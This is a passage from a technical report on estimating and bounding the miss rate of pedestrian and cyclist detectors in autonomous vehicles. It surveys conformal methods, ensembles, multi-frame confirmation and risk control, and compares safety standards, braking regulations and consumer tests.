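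Timans and colleagues' label sets averaged at most four of COCO's 80 classes. On KITTI, *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* used a different rule, and its sets averaged 1.77 classes with 99.85% coverage. Using the widest interval in each set lowered the overlap with the labelled boxes from 75.0% to 68.5% for fixed intervals and from 80.4% to 76.7% for scaled ones. Raising the box guarantee from 60% to 80% lowered the overlap further, to 59.0% for fixed intervals and 70.2% for scaled ones. A 90% guarantee would need even wider margins.

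### Small people, new conditions and missed detections

A coverage guarantee for the class "person" does not ensure the same coverage for small or hidden people. With the mix of sizes in BDD100K, intervals could cover 97% of medium and large people but only 73% of small ones and still reach 90% for the class. Timans and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data.

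Engineers can calibrate separately for groups within a class if the car's software can determine which group a person belongs to. This works for box size, which the detector outputs, but is harder for occlusion, because most detectors do not output how much of a person is hidden. Each added group also requires more data. Splitting cyclists into three sizes, by day and by night, creates six groups and raises the minimum number of calibration examples with the Bonferroni correction from 39 to 234. At the recommended 1,000 examples per group, the total is 6,000.

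The guarantee also does not hold if road conditions differ from those in the calibration images. Suppose the 90% interval from daytime images is plus or minus 3 pixels, but only 75% of errors at night are that small. Coverage then drops to 75% at night, and the detector's output does not show the drop. Scaled intervals may help if σ rises in the dark, but they carry no guarantee there either. Updating the detector's software can also change the coverage, because the calibration errors came from the old version.

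Coverage on CODA was almost as high as on BDD100K, even though the detector had trained only on BDD100K. But the experiment calibrated the intervals on CODA images and tested them on other CODA images, so it did not test whether they withstand a change in conditions after calibration. It does show that engineers can restore coverage by recalibrating on labelled images from the new conditions, if they have enough of them. Weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions, is another option, but it requires knowing how the conditions have changed.

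The most serious gap is that calibration and testing both leave out people the detector misses, because edge errors can be measured only for people with a matching box. Timans and colleagues discarded boxes with scores below 0.5 and required an overlap of at least 0.5 for a match. Andéol and colleagues stress that the guarantee applies only to correct detections and that the minimum overlap chosen strongly affects the margins.

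This rule especially favours people who appear small in the image, such as distant pedestrians. If a pedestrian is 10 pixels wide, a side edge that is off by more than 10 pixels always brings the overlap below 0.5. The box is then dropped from the data as a miss and does not count against the intervals. The remaining errors are therefore small, which probably explains some of the 99.9% coverage for small objects.

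Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, also use a conformal method to choose the score threshold, so the calculation includes missed objects, which edge intervals alone cannot account for. If a detector finds 70 of 100 cyclists and its intervals cover 90% of those it finds, it has correctly bounded the positions of 63, and the planner receives no interval for the 30 the detector missed.

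## People the detector misses: why there is no uncertainty estimate to act on

A detector attaches confidence scores and intervals only to the boxes it outputs. When it scores a pedestrian as background, its output is the same as for an empty road, so the planner has no uncertainty estimate that could make it slow down. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* says a miss "leaves no trace at run time". False detections are easier to find because, as *Failing to Learn* (2017) points out, test drivers notice when the car stops or swerves for nothing.

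An empty output still leaves some risk, which depends on how often the detector misses people. Let q be the probability that a person is on a given stretch of road before the detector has looked at it, and m the detector's miss rate. Ignoring false boxes,

P(person | no box) = q × m / (q × m + 1 − q)

Suppose the probability q that a person is present, before the detector runs, is 2%, and the detector's miss rate m is 20%. If the detector reports no one, the probability that a person is present is still 0.4%. If darkness raises the miss rate to 50%, that probability rises to 1.0%, which is high enough to justify braking if hitting a person is 99 times as bad as stopping for nothing. To make this calculation, the planner needs the miss rate in the current conditions, which an ordinary detector does not output.

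### Weak evidence that the system throws away

Khoshkdahan's team found low-scoring boxes around many of the pedestrians it counted as missed. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* tested YOLOv3 on KITTI and found that a large share of the pedestrian boxes scored only 0.0001 to 0.0005, though most of these were probably false detections.

Duplicate removal can also discard evidence. Suppose five overlapping boxes on a half-hidden cyclist each have a score of 0.2. Non-maximum suppression keeps one and deletes the other four, and a threshold of 0.25 then removes the remaining box. Several boxes in the same place may be better evidence of a cyclist than one box alone, but the planner receives none of them.

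The loss can be larger if the system removes duplicates across classes, because it can then delete the box of a pedestrian standing in front of a car as a duplicate of the car's box. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* measured an average precision of 53.2% for YOLOv8x on COCO with separate removal for each class, and 51.6% with removal across classes and a stricter overlap limit.

For other people, the detector produces no matching box at all, so lowering the score threshold would not recover them. The same study kept every YOLOv8x box with a score of at least 0.001, and 11% to 18% of the labelled objects still had no match. These objects include vehicles, so the share for pedestrians and cyclists may differ.

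### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, an ensemble combines networks with the same design but different random starting weights and a different order of training images. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and runs it repeatedly, each time with a random share of its units switched off. In both cases, the combined probability is the average

P = (1/M) × Σ P_i

where P_i is the probability from network or run i, and M is the number of them.

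The spread of the networks' predictions around their average indicates the epistemic uncertainty. If five networks all assign a probability of 0.5 that a shape seen at dusk is a pedestrian, the image itself is probably ambiguous. If they assign 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95, the average is again 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.38. In that case the training images did not determine the answer, and it depends on chance differences between the networks.

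Feng and colleagues measured processing speed using RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, on a Titan V graphics card. The ordinary detector processed 22 images a second, an ensemble of five processed 6.1, and dropout with ten runs processed 2.6. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres between images at 6.1 images a second, and 5.3 metres at 2.6. Running the networks in parallel would shorten the delay but require more hardware.

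Some evidence links higher estimates to unfamiliar objects. Feng and colleagues cite studies that linked epistemic uncertainty to objects unlike the training examples, and one in which filtering by dropout uncertainty removed more errors on such objects than filtering by the ordinary score. But comparing predictions still requires a box. If all five networks score someone in an unusual wheelchair at 0.001, the scores match, so the estimated uncertainty is low even though every network has missed the person.

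An ensemble can help if at least one of its networks detects the person. If five networks each missed 20% of people independently, only 0.03% of people would be missed by all five. But networks trained on the same images tend to miss the same people, so the true figure is probably much higher.

Dropout did help with low-scoring pedestrians in the KITTI test. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* ran the detector 30 times with dropout and trained a small classifier on the results to separate correct boxes from false ones. It also tested a gradient measure, which is how much training would change the network's weights if the predicted box were the true label. A large change suggests high uncertainty about the box.

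The test images contained 1,152 pedestrians. The table shows roughly how many false boxes each method had to accept to keep misses to 50.

| Method | False boxes in 2,000 images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 1,200 |
| Dropout or gradient measure | 600 to 700 |
| Both, plus information from the deleted duplicates | 450 |

At about 1,100 false boxes, the classifiers reduced misses to almost zero, while the ordinary score left more than 50 misses. These counts probably exclude pedestrians with no box, since the classifiers can score only boxes. The classifiers were also trained on KITTI images like those in the test, so the result does not show how well they would work in another city or at night.

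### From BDD100K to KITTI and Lyft

Feng and colleagues also tested these methods under the distribution shift mentioned earlier, with models trained on BDD100K and applied to KITTI and Lyft. The table gives mean average precision in percent for cars and persons together.

| Method | BDD100K | KITTI | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 40.6 | 37.1 | 5.3 |
| With learned variances | 41.1 | 39.2 | 6.0 |
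| With learned variances and dropout | 40.4 | 38.9 | 6.0 |
| Ensemble of five with learned variances | 41.9 | 39.5 | 6.0 |

None of the methods prevented the collapse on Lyft. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates were not much better than those of a single network with learned variances, and adding dropout made them worse. Feng and colleagues concluded that the improvement did not justify the extra computation. They suggest that training on 70,000 images had left little epistemic uncertainty to find. This is plausible for BDD100K, but less so for Lyft, where the detectors had not learned to handle the images.

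The uncertainty estimates for the box edges looked almost as good on Lyft as on BDD100K, even though average precision had fallen by about 35 points. Feng and colleagues think this may be because they assessed only boxes that overlapped a labelled object by at least 0.7. This excluded everyone the detector had missed or placed badly, probably most of the people in Lyft. An engineer who looked only at the uncertainty of matched boxes could therefore conclude that the detector had performed well on the new images.

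### Lower thresholds and confirmation over several frames

The simplest way to recover people with low detection scores is to lower the confidence threshold. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sahu, Sural and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect for YOLOv8x on 1,484 nuImages images. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.01 raised the number of correct boxes from 3,349 to 4,818 and the number of false ones from 938 to 1,864. These counts combine pedestrians, vehicles, barriers and traffic cones.

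Waiting for later frames to confirm a box removes many false boxes, but it can also remove boxes around real people. Suppose a false box appears at a given spot in 10% of frames, while the detector finds a faint pedestrian in 30%. If the system requires a box in three frames in a row, 0.1% of the false boxes pass, but only 2.7% of the pedestrians do. Requiring a box in at least three of ten frames lets through 62% of the pedestrians and 7% of the false boxes. But at 20 frames a second, ten frames take half a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time.

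These percentages assume that each frame is an independent test. Clothing, posture, lighting and parked cars hardly change in a twentieth of a second, so a detector that misses a person in one frame is more likely to miss them in the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) makes the same argument about vehicles, and shows a lidar detector losing a car for three time steps before finding it again. False alarms can persist too, because a poster of a person looks much the same in every frame.

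Researchers can represent such runs of misses with a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the detector missed the object in the previous frame. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used these chains to simulate detection gaps averaging up to 10 seconds. The table compares independent misses with a chain in which 90% of misses are followed by another miss. The detector misses the person in 20% of frames in both cases, but the average gap in the chain is ten frames, or half a second.

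| Misses in a row | Chance if independent | Chance if persistent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,125 | 1 in 8 |
| 14 | 1 in 6 billion | 1 in 20 |

The last row comes from a case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), where a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Multiplying single-frame miss rates would make such a run seem practically impossible, but it would be quite common if misses persisted from frame to frame. *The missing link* (2021) calls for an explicit link between a detector's single-frame errors and the hazards that arise over a sequence of frames.

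An engineer can easily check the independence assumption with labelled video by comparing the miss rate over all frames with the miss rate in frames that follow a miss. If misses are independent, the two rates are equal. The check should cover pedestrians and cyclists separately, and ideally day and night as well.

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* allows for persistent misses by giving each tracked object a hidden state that marks whether the detector can currently find it. After a few frames without a detection, the tracker can treat the object as present but undetectable, where an ordinary tracker might treat it as gone. This would help with a pedestrian the detector loses partway through a crossing, but not with one it has never detected.

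### Changing the image and comparing the scores

A system can also test whether a low-scoring detection persists after small changes to the image. Sahu and colleagues altered the hue, saturation or brightness of each detected object, ran the detector again and measured how much the score and the box changed. On average, the variance in the score was about four times as high for false boxes as for correct ones.

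They then used this variance as a filter.

| Score threshold | Filter | Correct boxes | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 3,349 | 938 |
| 0.01 | None | 4,818 | 1,864 |
| 0.01 | Strict | 3,719 | 685 |
| 0.01 | Lenient | 4,156 | 908 |

With the lenient filter, the system produced 807 more correct boxes than at the usual threshold and slightly fewer false ones. But the filter also deleted 662 correct boxes that the low threshold had let through. It treats an unstable score as a sign of a false alarm, although a real pedestrian in poor light may also get an unstable score. For braking, it would be safer to label such boxes with a low probability and pass them on than to delete them.

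Sahu and colleagues appear to have chosen the filter's settings on the test images themselves, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The method ran at 5 frames a second on an Nvidia L4 graphics card. It alters only objects that already have a box, so it cannot find a person whose score is below 0.01.

### Uncertainty about the whole image

When a detector works poorly on a whole scene, an overall warning could be useful even without a box for each person. Oksuz and colleagues calculate an image's uncertainty by averaging one minus the score over the three highest-scoring boxes. If it exceeds a limit, the system rejects the image and asks for human help. A driverless car would have to slow down or stop instead.

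A Faster R-CNN detector trained on nuImages was tested on BDD100K street scenes and on unrelated pictures, such as plants, animals and house numbers. In random pairs of one street scene and one unrelated picture, the unrelated picture had the higher uncertainty 97.3% of the time. Averaging the uncertainty over all the boxes in an image reduced this to 84.1%, because most images had many meaningless low-scoring boxes. In a similar test on everyday pictures, uncertainty rose with the severity of artificial blur, noise and fog, and average precision fell as uncertainty rose. The measure could therefore help to detect a dirty lens or thick fog.

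This image-level uncertainty is much less useful for a single missed pedestrian. If the three best boxes are cars with scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, the uncertainty is 0.08, whether or not the image also contains a pedestrian with a score of 0.02. An empty road has high uncertainty because it has no confident boxes, even though the detector has missed no one. Oksuz and colleagues used street images in which they had blacked out every labelled object to choose the threshold for rejection. The measure mainly shows whether the detector has found something familiar, so uncertainty can be low even when the detector has missed a pedestrian.

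Oksuz and colleagues wanted the system to accept the BDD100K images, although they came from a different dataset, and their reported accuracy implies that it accepted at least 83% of them. According to the summary in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, the detector missed 58% of the labelled objects in these images at its chosen score threshold, even though a box needed an overlap of only 0.1 to count as a match, while 13% of its boxes were false.

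### Estimating whether the road is free

A planner needs an estimate of which parts of the road are safe to drive on, and a system can produce one directly. In *Calibrated Perception Uncertainty Across Objects and Regions in Bird’s-Eye-View*, Kängsepp and Kull (2022) trained FIERY, a network that converts images from six cameras into a grid seen from above, on the pedestrians in nuScenes. For each half-metre-square cell, the network outputs the probability that a pedestrian is there.

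To estimate the probability of an undetected pedestrian, they considered an area of 10 by 20 metres in front of the car and excluded the cells around pedestrians the system had already found. They added up the probabilities in the remaining cells and divided by five, the typical number of cells a pedestrian covers. If all 800 cells have a probability of 0.0001, for example, the sum is 0.08 and the estimate is 1.6%. A planner could use this figure to choose a speed, even though no single cell would count as a detection.

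The original estimates were mostly too low. Calibrating each cell separately raised the calibration error from 1.1 to 6.9 percentage points, probably because small errors add up over hundreds of cells. Calibrating the estimate for the whole area reduced the error to 0.3 points.

That small error is weak evidence that the estimates are useful, because the 4,096 test frames had only 30 undetected pedestrians in the area, or about 0.7 per 100 frames. A system that always gave a probability of 0.7% would have had almost no calibration error but would have been useless for deciding when to slow down. Kängsepp and Kull call for more data. They also found that FIERY spread its pedestrian predictions over too large an area, which made the estimated risk too high for practical driving.

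This grid also does not fully test whether the road is free. It covers only pedestrians, so every cell can still have a low probability when the network does not recognise a person. A network that learned to recognise clear road surface could flag an unfamiliar wheelchair because it is not road, but darkness or glare could still hide both the person and the road.

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) argues that checking for missed objects requires a redundant sensor source, and it uses an occupancy grid for the check. A second network that processes the same camera images may correct some of the first network's errors, but it cannot restore detail the camera never recorded.

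### Setting a limit on the miss rate

Conformal risk control, a relative of the method behind conformal intervals, can limit the average miss rate by choosing the score threshold. The engineer runs the detector on n labelled images and calculates the share of objects it misses in each image at every possible threshold. If R is the average of these shares and α the accepted miss rate, the engineer chooses the highest threshold for which

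(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 images and an accepted miss rate α of 20%, R can be at most 19.2%. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everyone in the next image. If that image comes from the same conditions as the others, its expected miss rate is at most α.

Andéol and colleagues made this the first step of their sequential method, but the losses they tested for it depend only on the number of boxes. If an image contains three people and the detector returns three boxes on trees, the loss is zero. When they allowed an average shortage of 2%, the transformer DETR kept 18.9 boxes per COCO image, compared with about seven objects per image. Their calculation also starts after duplicate removal, so it cannot recover a person whose box was deleted as a duplicate.

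Averaging the loss over images can also hide missed people, because an image without objects has a loss of zero. If half the calibration images show empty roads, a 20% limit on the average loss allows the detector to miss 40% of the people in the other half. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating only on images that contain people, or by averaging over people.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* used a stricter loss that counts an object as found only if a box overlaps it enough. It set the accepted miss rate at 20% and tested YOLOv8x on BDD100K and on DAWN, a collection of traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand.

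| Images | Where the threshold came from | Objects missed | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All weather together | 25% | Not given |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | The same weather | 19% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28% to 36% | Not given |
| BDD100K, night | The same conditions | About 20% | 43 to 117 |

The method kept the miss rate within the limit only when the calibration images matched the conditions. At night, even a limit of one missed object in five meant accepting up to 117 false boxes per image, or more than 2,000 a second at 20 frames a second. The threshold also has to suit the current conditions, and the study's attempts to identify the weather from camera images did not reliably detect fog. The limit covers vehicles, two-wheelers and people together, so the miss rate for pedestrians alone could be well above 20%.

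The study therefore proposes choosing instead how many false alarms, λ, avoiding one miss is worth. The system then keeps a box when its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), the same form as the rule for braking. A separate model estimates that probability from the detector's outputs. With λ set to 10, the cutoff is 9.1%, but in DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes whose estimates were near the cutoff were real. The system would therefore discard some boxes in fog that it should keep.

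Neither rule can bring the miss rate below the share of objects for which the detector never produces a box, which was 11% to 18% in these tests. If an engineer sets a limit of 5%, no threshold satisfies the formula. The engineer can learn this from the calculation before the car is on the road, and then has to improve the detector, add another sensor or restrict where and how fast the car drives.

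## What standards, regulations and test programmes require for pedestrians and cyclists

None of the main standards or regulations sets a limit on a detector's miss rate, so an engineer who wants one has to choose it. Process standards describe how engineers should find and control risks. Binding rules determine which cars a manufacturer may sell, and consumer tests compare those cars for buyers. The braking rules and consumer tests contain figures only for how the whole car behaves in front of a test dummy.

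### Process standards

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a memory error that corrupts an image. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible injury (S0 to S3), how often the car is in the relevant situation (E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to prevent the harm (C0 to C3). The three ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. For a failure to brake for a pedestrian in town, engineers might choose S3 and E4, which gives level B if an attentive driver could easily step in (C1) and level D if there is no driver (C3).

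For level D, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, but it sets no target for a detector's accuracy. A network that misses a wheelchair user because its training images showed no wheelchair users has not malfunctioned, so the miss is outside the standard's scope.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault. Engineers look for weaknesses in the design, such as poor detection of narrow outlines, and for conditions that expose them, such as a low sun or reflective strips on dark clothing. They try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, including ones they have not yet discovered. The standard doesn't set numbers for how much remaining risk is acceptable or how much testing would demonstrate it, so the manufacturer must define both.

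ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. Engineers derive requirements for the network and its data from the vehicle's safety requirements. For a pedestrian detector, these might include a maximum miss rate at 40 metres and a minimum number of night-time cyclists in the test images, with the engineers again choosing the values.

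UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, including perception and machine learning. An assessor checks whether the argument is complete and well supported, but the standard sets no minimum performance for detection.

None of the four standards sets a maximum calibration error or a minimum coverage for bounding-box intervals, but they give engineers a reason to measure both. For example, a manufacturer whose planner brakes at a probability of 0.01 could hardly justify that design under ISO 21448 without evidence that such low scores are reliable. All four are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

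### The US rule on automatic emergency braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 applies to new cars, vans and pickups up to 4,536 kg. Its current text, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), contains six pedestrian tests.

| Dummy | Car's speed | Dummy's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, to a quarter of the car's width | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Day |
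| Adult crossing from the right, to the middle of the car | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left, to the middle of the car | 10–60 km/h | 8 km/h | Day |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars on the right | 10–50 km/h | 5 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing with their back to the car | 10–55 km/h | 0 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead of the car, in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | 5 km/h | Day and dark |

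The car has to warn the driver and brake without touching the dummy. NHTSA may choose any speed in the range. Daylight means at least 2,000 lux and darkness at most 0.2 lux. The dark tests take place once with low beams and once with high beams.

These tests are demanding for a detector. With the half-second delay and hard braking assumed earlier, a car at 60 km/h has to detect a crossing adult about 26 metres away to stop in time. The dummy is then still 2.1 metres from the middle of the car's path, more than a metre outside the path of a car 1.9 metres wide, so the system has to predict that the dummy will keep walking.

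The child test leaves even less time. If the parked cars are as close to the car's path as the rule allows, a camera in the middle of the windscreen gets a clear view of the child only about 1.6 seconds before impact. At 50 km/h, the car is then about 23 metres away and needs 19 metres to stop. That leaves less than 0.3 seconds, or about five frames at 20 frames a second, for any confirmation beyond the half-second delay.

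The rule also limits needless braking, but only in two tests, both at 80 km/h. The car has to drive over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, without adding more than 0.25 g of braking. Neither test includes a poster or a reflection of a person.

FMVSS 127 comes closest to an uncertainty requirement in its section on malfunctions. The system must check itself continuously, including for blocked sensors, and notify the driver if it can no longer meet the braking requirements. A similar function is at issue in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla, although the standard does not mention glare.

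There is no test with a cyclist or with a person pushing a bicycle, as in the Tempe crash. The pedestrian requirements apply only up to 73 km/h, so they do not cover most highway driving.

### The disputed US deadline

The US rule on automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, dates from May 2024. That November, NHTSA corrected an error in the test with the hidden child (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Litigation and a regulatory freeze then left manufacturers unsure whether the rule would take effect (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

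On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published in the Federal Register, and the current deadlines remain in force until NHTSA issues a final rule.

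NHTSA's reason is that the technology has progressed more slowly than expected. In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. When NHTSA tested five vehicles in 2023, only one passed all the required tests and the other four each failed at least two, according to Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report*. Teledyne FLIR makes thermal cameras and benefits if ordinary sensors look inadequate, but AAA's night tests also showed large differences between cars.

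By December 2026, 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary commitment to install automatic braking on nearly all their US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg), according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The dispute is now about how well it must work. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the federal delay unnecessary in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group found the decision especially hard to understand while the government was speeding up the introduction of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

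One of the five vehicles tested in 2023 passed, which suggests that the requirements are achievable, at least for a light car. That vehicle was the smallest and lightest of the five, so the results do not show that a heavy pickup could pass by 2029. NHTSA has also requested data on needless braking, which matters because a manufacturer could pass more of the pedestrian tests by making the system brake on weaker evidence.

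### UN Regulation 152

UN Regulation 152 covers automatic braking in cars and vans in the European Union, Japan and other countries that apply it. Unlike the US rule, it includes cyclists. In its tests, a pedestrian crosses at up to 5 km/h and a bicycle at 10 to 15 km/h, both in full view of the car, which approaches at 20 to 60 km/h. The EU has required automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists on new car types since July 2024 and on all new cars since July 2026.

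The required performance applies in daylight, at 2,000 lux or more. At night the system must not switch itself off or change its strategy without good reason, but the regulation sets no minimum speed reduction. Even in daylight, the regulation allows the car to hit the dummy at a reduced speed in the faster tests. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists higher speeds and the ban on any contact as the main ways the US rule is stricter.

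Regulation 152 was among nearly 100 UN regulations up for amendment in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that countries adopted 92 amendments at the WP.29 meeting that month to adapt older regulations to automated vehicles. The change to Regulation 152 was probably one of these, in which case its pedestrian and cyclist tests would stay the same.

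### Rules for automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft, which takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The forum also established a parallel Global Technical Regulation under another treaty, to which the United States belongs. Countries that voted for it have to consider it for their own laws but need not adopt it.

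Neither the UN Regulation nor the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems prescribes fixed tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must present a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or assessor reviews the case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel regulation requires evidence from simulation, track tests and real-road tests, followed by monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

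The requirements for perception are qualitative. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft of the parallel regulation required the system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" the driving task. Manufacturers also have to describe the operational design domain, including light, weather and other road users. A company could therefore exclude unlit roads where its cameras perform poorly from the domain, but it could not include city streets without including pedestrians.

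Even the comparison with a human driver has no agreed measure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed clarification that would have manufacturers explain how they applied this comparison, without presuming that any approach is better than another. One manufacturer might compare crash rates, while another might model how quickly an attentive driver would brake for a child.

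The older UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is more specific. It requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h. The regulation originally applied only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so its one numerical pedestrian requirement covers an event that is rare on those roads.

The European Commission (2022) adopted Regulation 2022/1426, which sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. As first adopted, the rules applied only to small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. They give one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible acceptance criterion, but manufacturers can justify a different one. This limit counts deaths both inside and outside the vehicle, so it implies no specific limit for pedestrian or cyclist deaths and no maximum miss rate for a detector.

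The United States has no binding performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA plans to seek comments on tests for automated driving systems. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency also withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating these systems.

### Consumer tests by Euro NCAP and IIHS

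Euro NCAP, a European testing body backed by governments and motoring clubs, tests the widest range of scenarios. Its pedestrian tests include adults crossing from either side, adults walking along the road, a child emerging from behind parked cars, and a person crossing as the car turns. In its cyclist tests, a dummy crosses in front of the car or rides ahead of it. A more recent test checks whether the car warns an occupant about to open a door into a cyclist's path. Euro NCAP has tested pedestrian braking at night since 2018.

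Euro NCAP scores do not directly measure how well a car detects pedestrians and cyclists. Under the *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (2019), even a car with an excellent detector received no points for pedestrian or cyclist braking if it scored below 22 points in tests of how its bonnet and bumper injure a pedestrian. In 2026, Euro NCAP reorganised its ratings into four stages, one of them for crash avoidance. The single score for that stage combines many scenarios, so it is a poor measure of how a car performs with cyclists or in darkness.

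IIHS runs a smaller pedestrian test in the United States. An adult or a child crosses in front of a car travelling at 20 or 40 km/h, and an adult walks along the lane as the car approaches at 40 or 60 km/h. IIHS repeats the adult scenarios in the dark. In its first night ratings, in 2022, four of 23 models received the top rating, and more than half received the lowest rating or no credit.

These results influenced regulation. IIHS's president told Carrier Management (2024) that the institute had asked NHTSA to require pedestrian detection in the dark after its research found that existing systems performed poorly there.

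NHTSA also has a consumer programme. In September 2026, it announced that 102 models from 10 manufacturers had met new criteria for pedestrian protection. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* explains that these tests measure injuries to the head, hips and legs after a car has hit someone. These results do not cover pedestrian braking, which the programme evaluates separately.

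The table compares the requirements.

| Requirement | Cyclists | Children | Darkness | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | No set test | No set test | No set test | Manufacturer's own criteria, with evidence |
| FMVSS 127 | No | Yes, by day | Yes, adults only | No contact |
| UN Regulation 152 | Yes, crossing | No test with a hidden child | No set performance | No contact at lower speeds, limited impact speed at higher ones |
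| UN Regulation 185 | No set test | No set test | No set test | Safety case accepted by the authority |
| Euro NCAP | Yes, several scenarios | Yes | Yes, for pedestrians | Points |
| IIHS pedestrian test | No | Yes, by day | Yes, adults only | Points for reducing speed |

Neither FMVSS 127 nor the IIHS programme includes a test with a child pedestrian in the dark. In Li and colleagues' tests, detectors missed children much more often than adults, so passing the night test with an adult is weak evidence that a system will detect a child at night.

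### What a pass with a dummy shows

A track test checks the whole chain from camera to brakes. A car that stops from 60 km/h for the crossing adult dummy has detected it in time, predicted its path well enough and braked hard. An image benchmark can't show whether a system confirms a detection too slowly, or detects a person and then fails to brake, as the Tesla tested by AAA did twice in daylight.

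A test result applies only to a narrow set of conditions. FMVSS 127 tests use a dry, nearly level road and clean sensors, with no rain or fog. Testers do not drive toward a low sun, and they keep other objects at least 7.4 metres from the car's path unless the test calls for them. A real street has trees, signs and other people near the kerb, which make both misses and false alarms more likely.

Manufacturers also know the dummy's size, shape and movement before the test, and they can train or adjust a detector on it. Real people vary far more. For example, a test with only black clothing would not have revealed that the Mazda CX-5 in Kidd and Spivey's study failed to slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips.

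The standing dummy in FMVSS 127 keeps its legs still, which may make it harder to detect. However, it faces away from the car, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues found people easiest to detect from behind. The rule does not test a standing person seen from the side, although people waiting to cross often stand side-on to approaching cars.

The number of runs further limits the conclusion. If a car avoids the dummy in five runs out of five, its true failure rate in that test could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 20 successful runs, the upper limit is 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 runs without a failure for each combination of scenario, speed and lighting.

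A pass also doesn't show how confident the detector was. The detector might have scored the dummy at 0.95 or only just above the threshold, where a slightly darker jacket could have led to a collision. If manufacturers had to record the score and estimated position in every frame of the test, regulators could check when the system first detected the dummy and whether its stated position error was realistic.

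### Whether rules should set a figure for perception

Regulators have reasons not to set a minimum accuracy for detectors. How far away a detector must recognise people depends on the vehicle's stopping distance, which is about 3 metres for a shuttle at 15 km/h and 62 metres for a car at 100 km/h. A lidar may also detect people the camera misses, so a safe vehicle could fail a limit set on camera misses alone.

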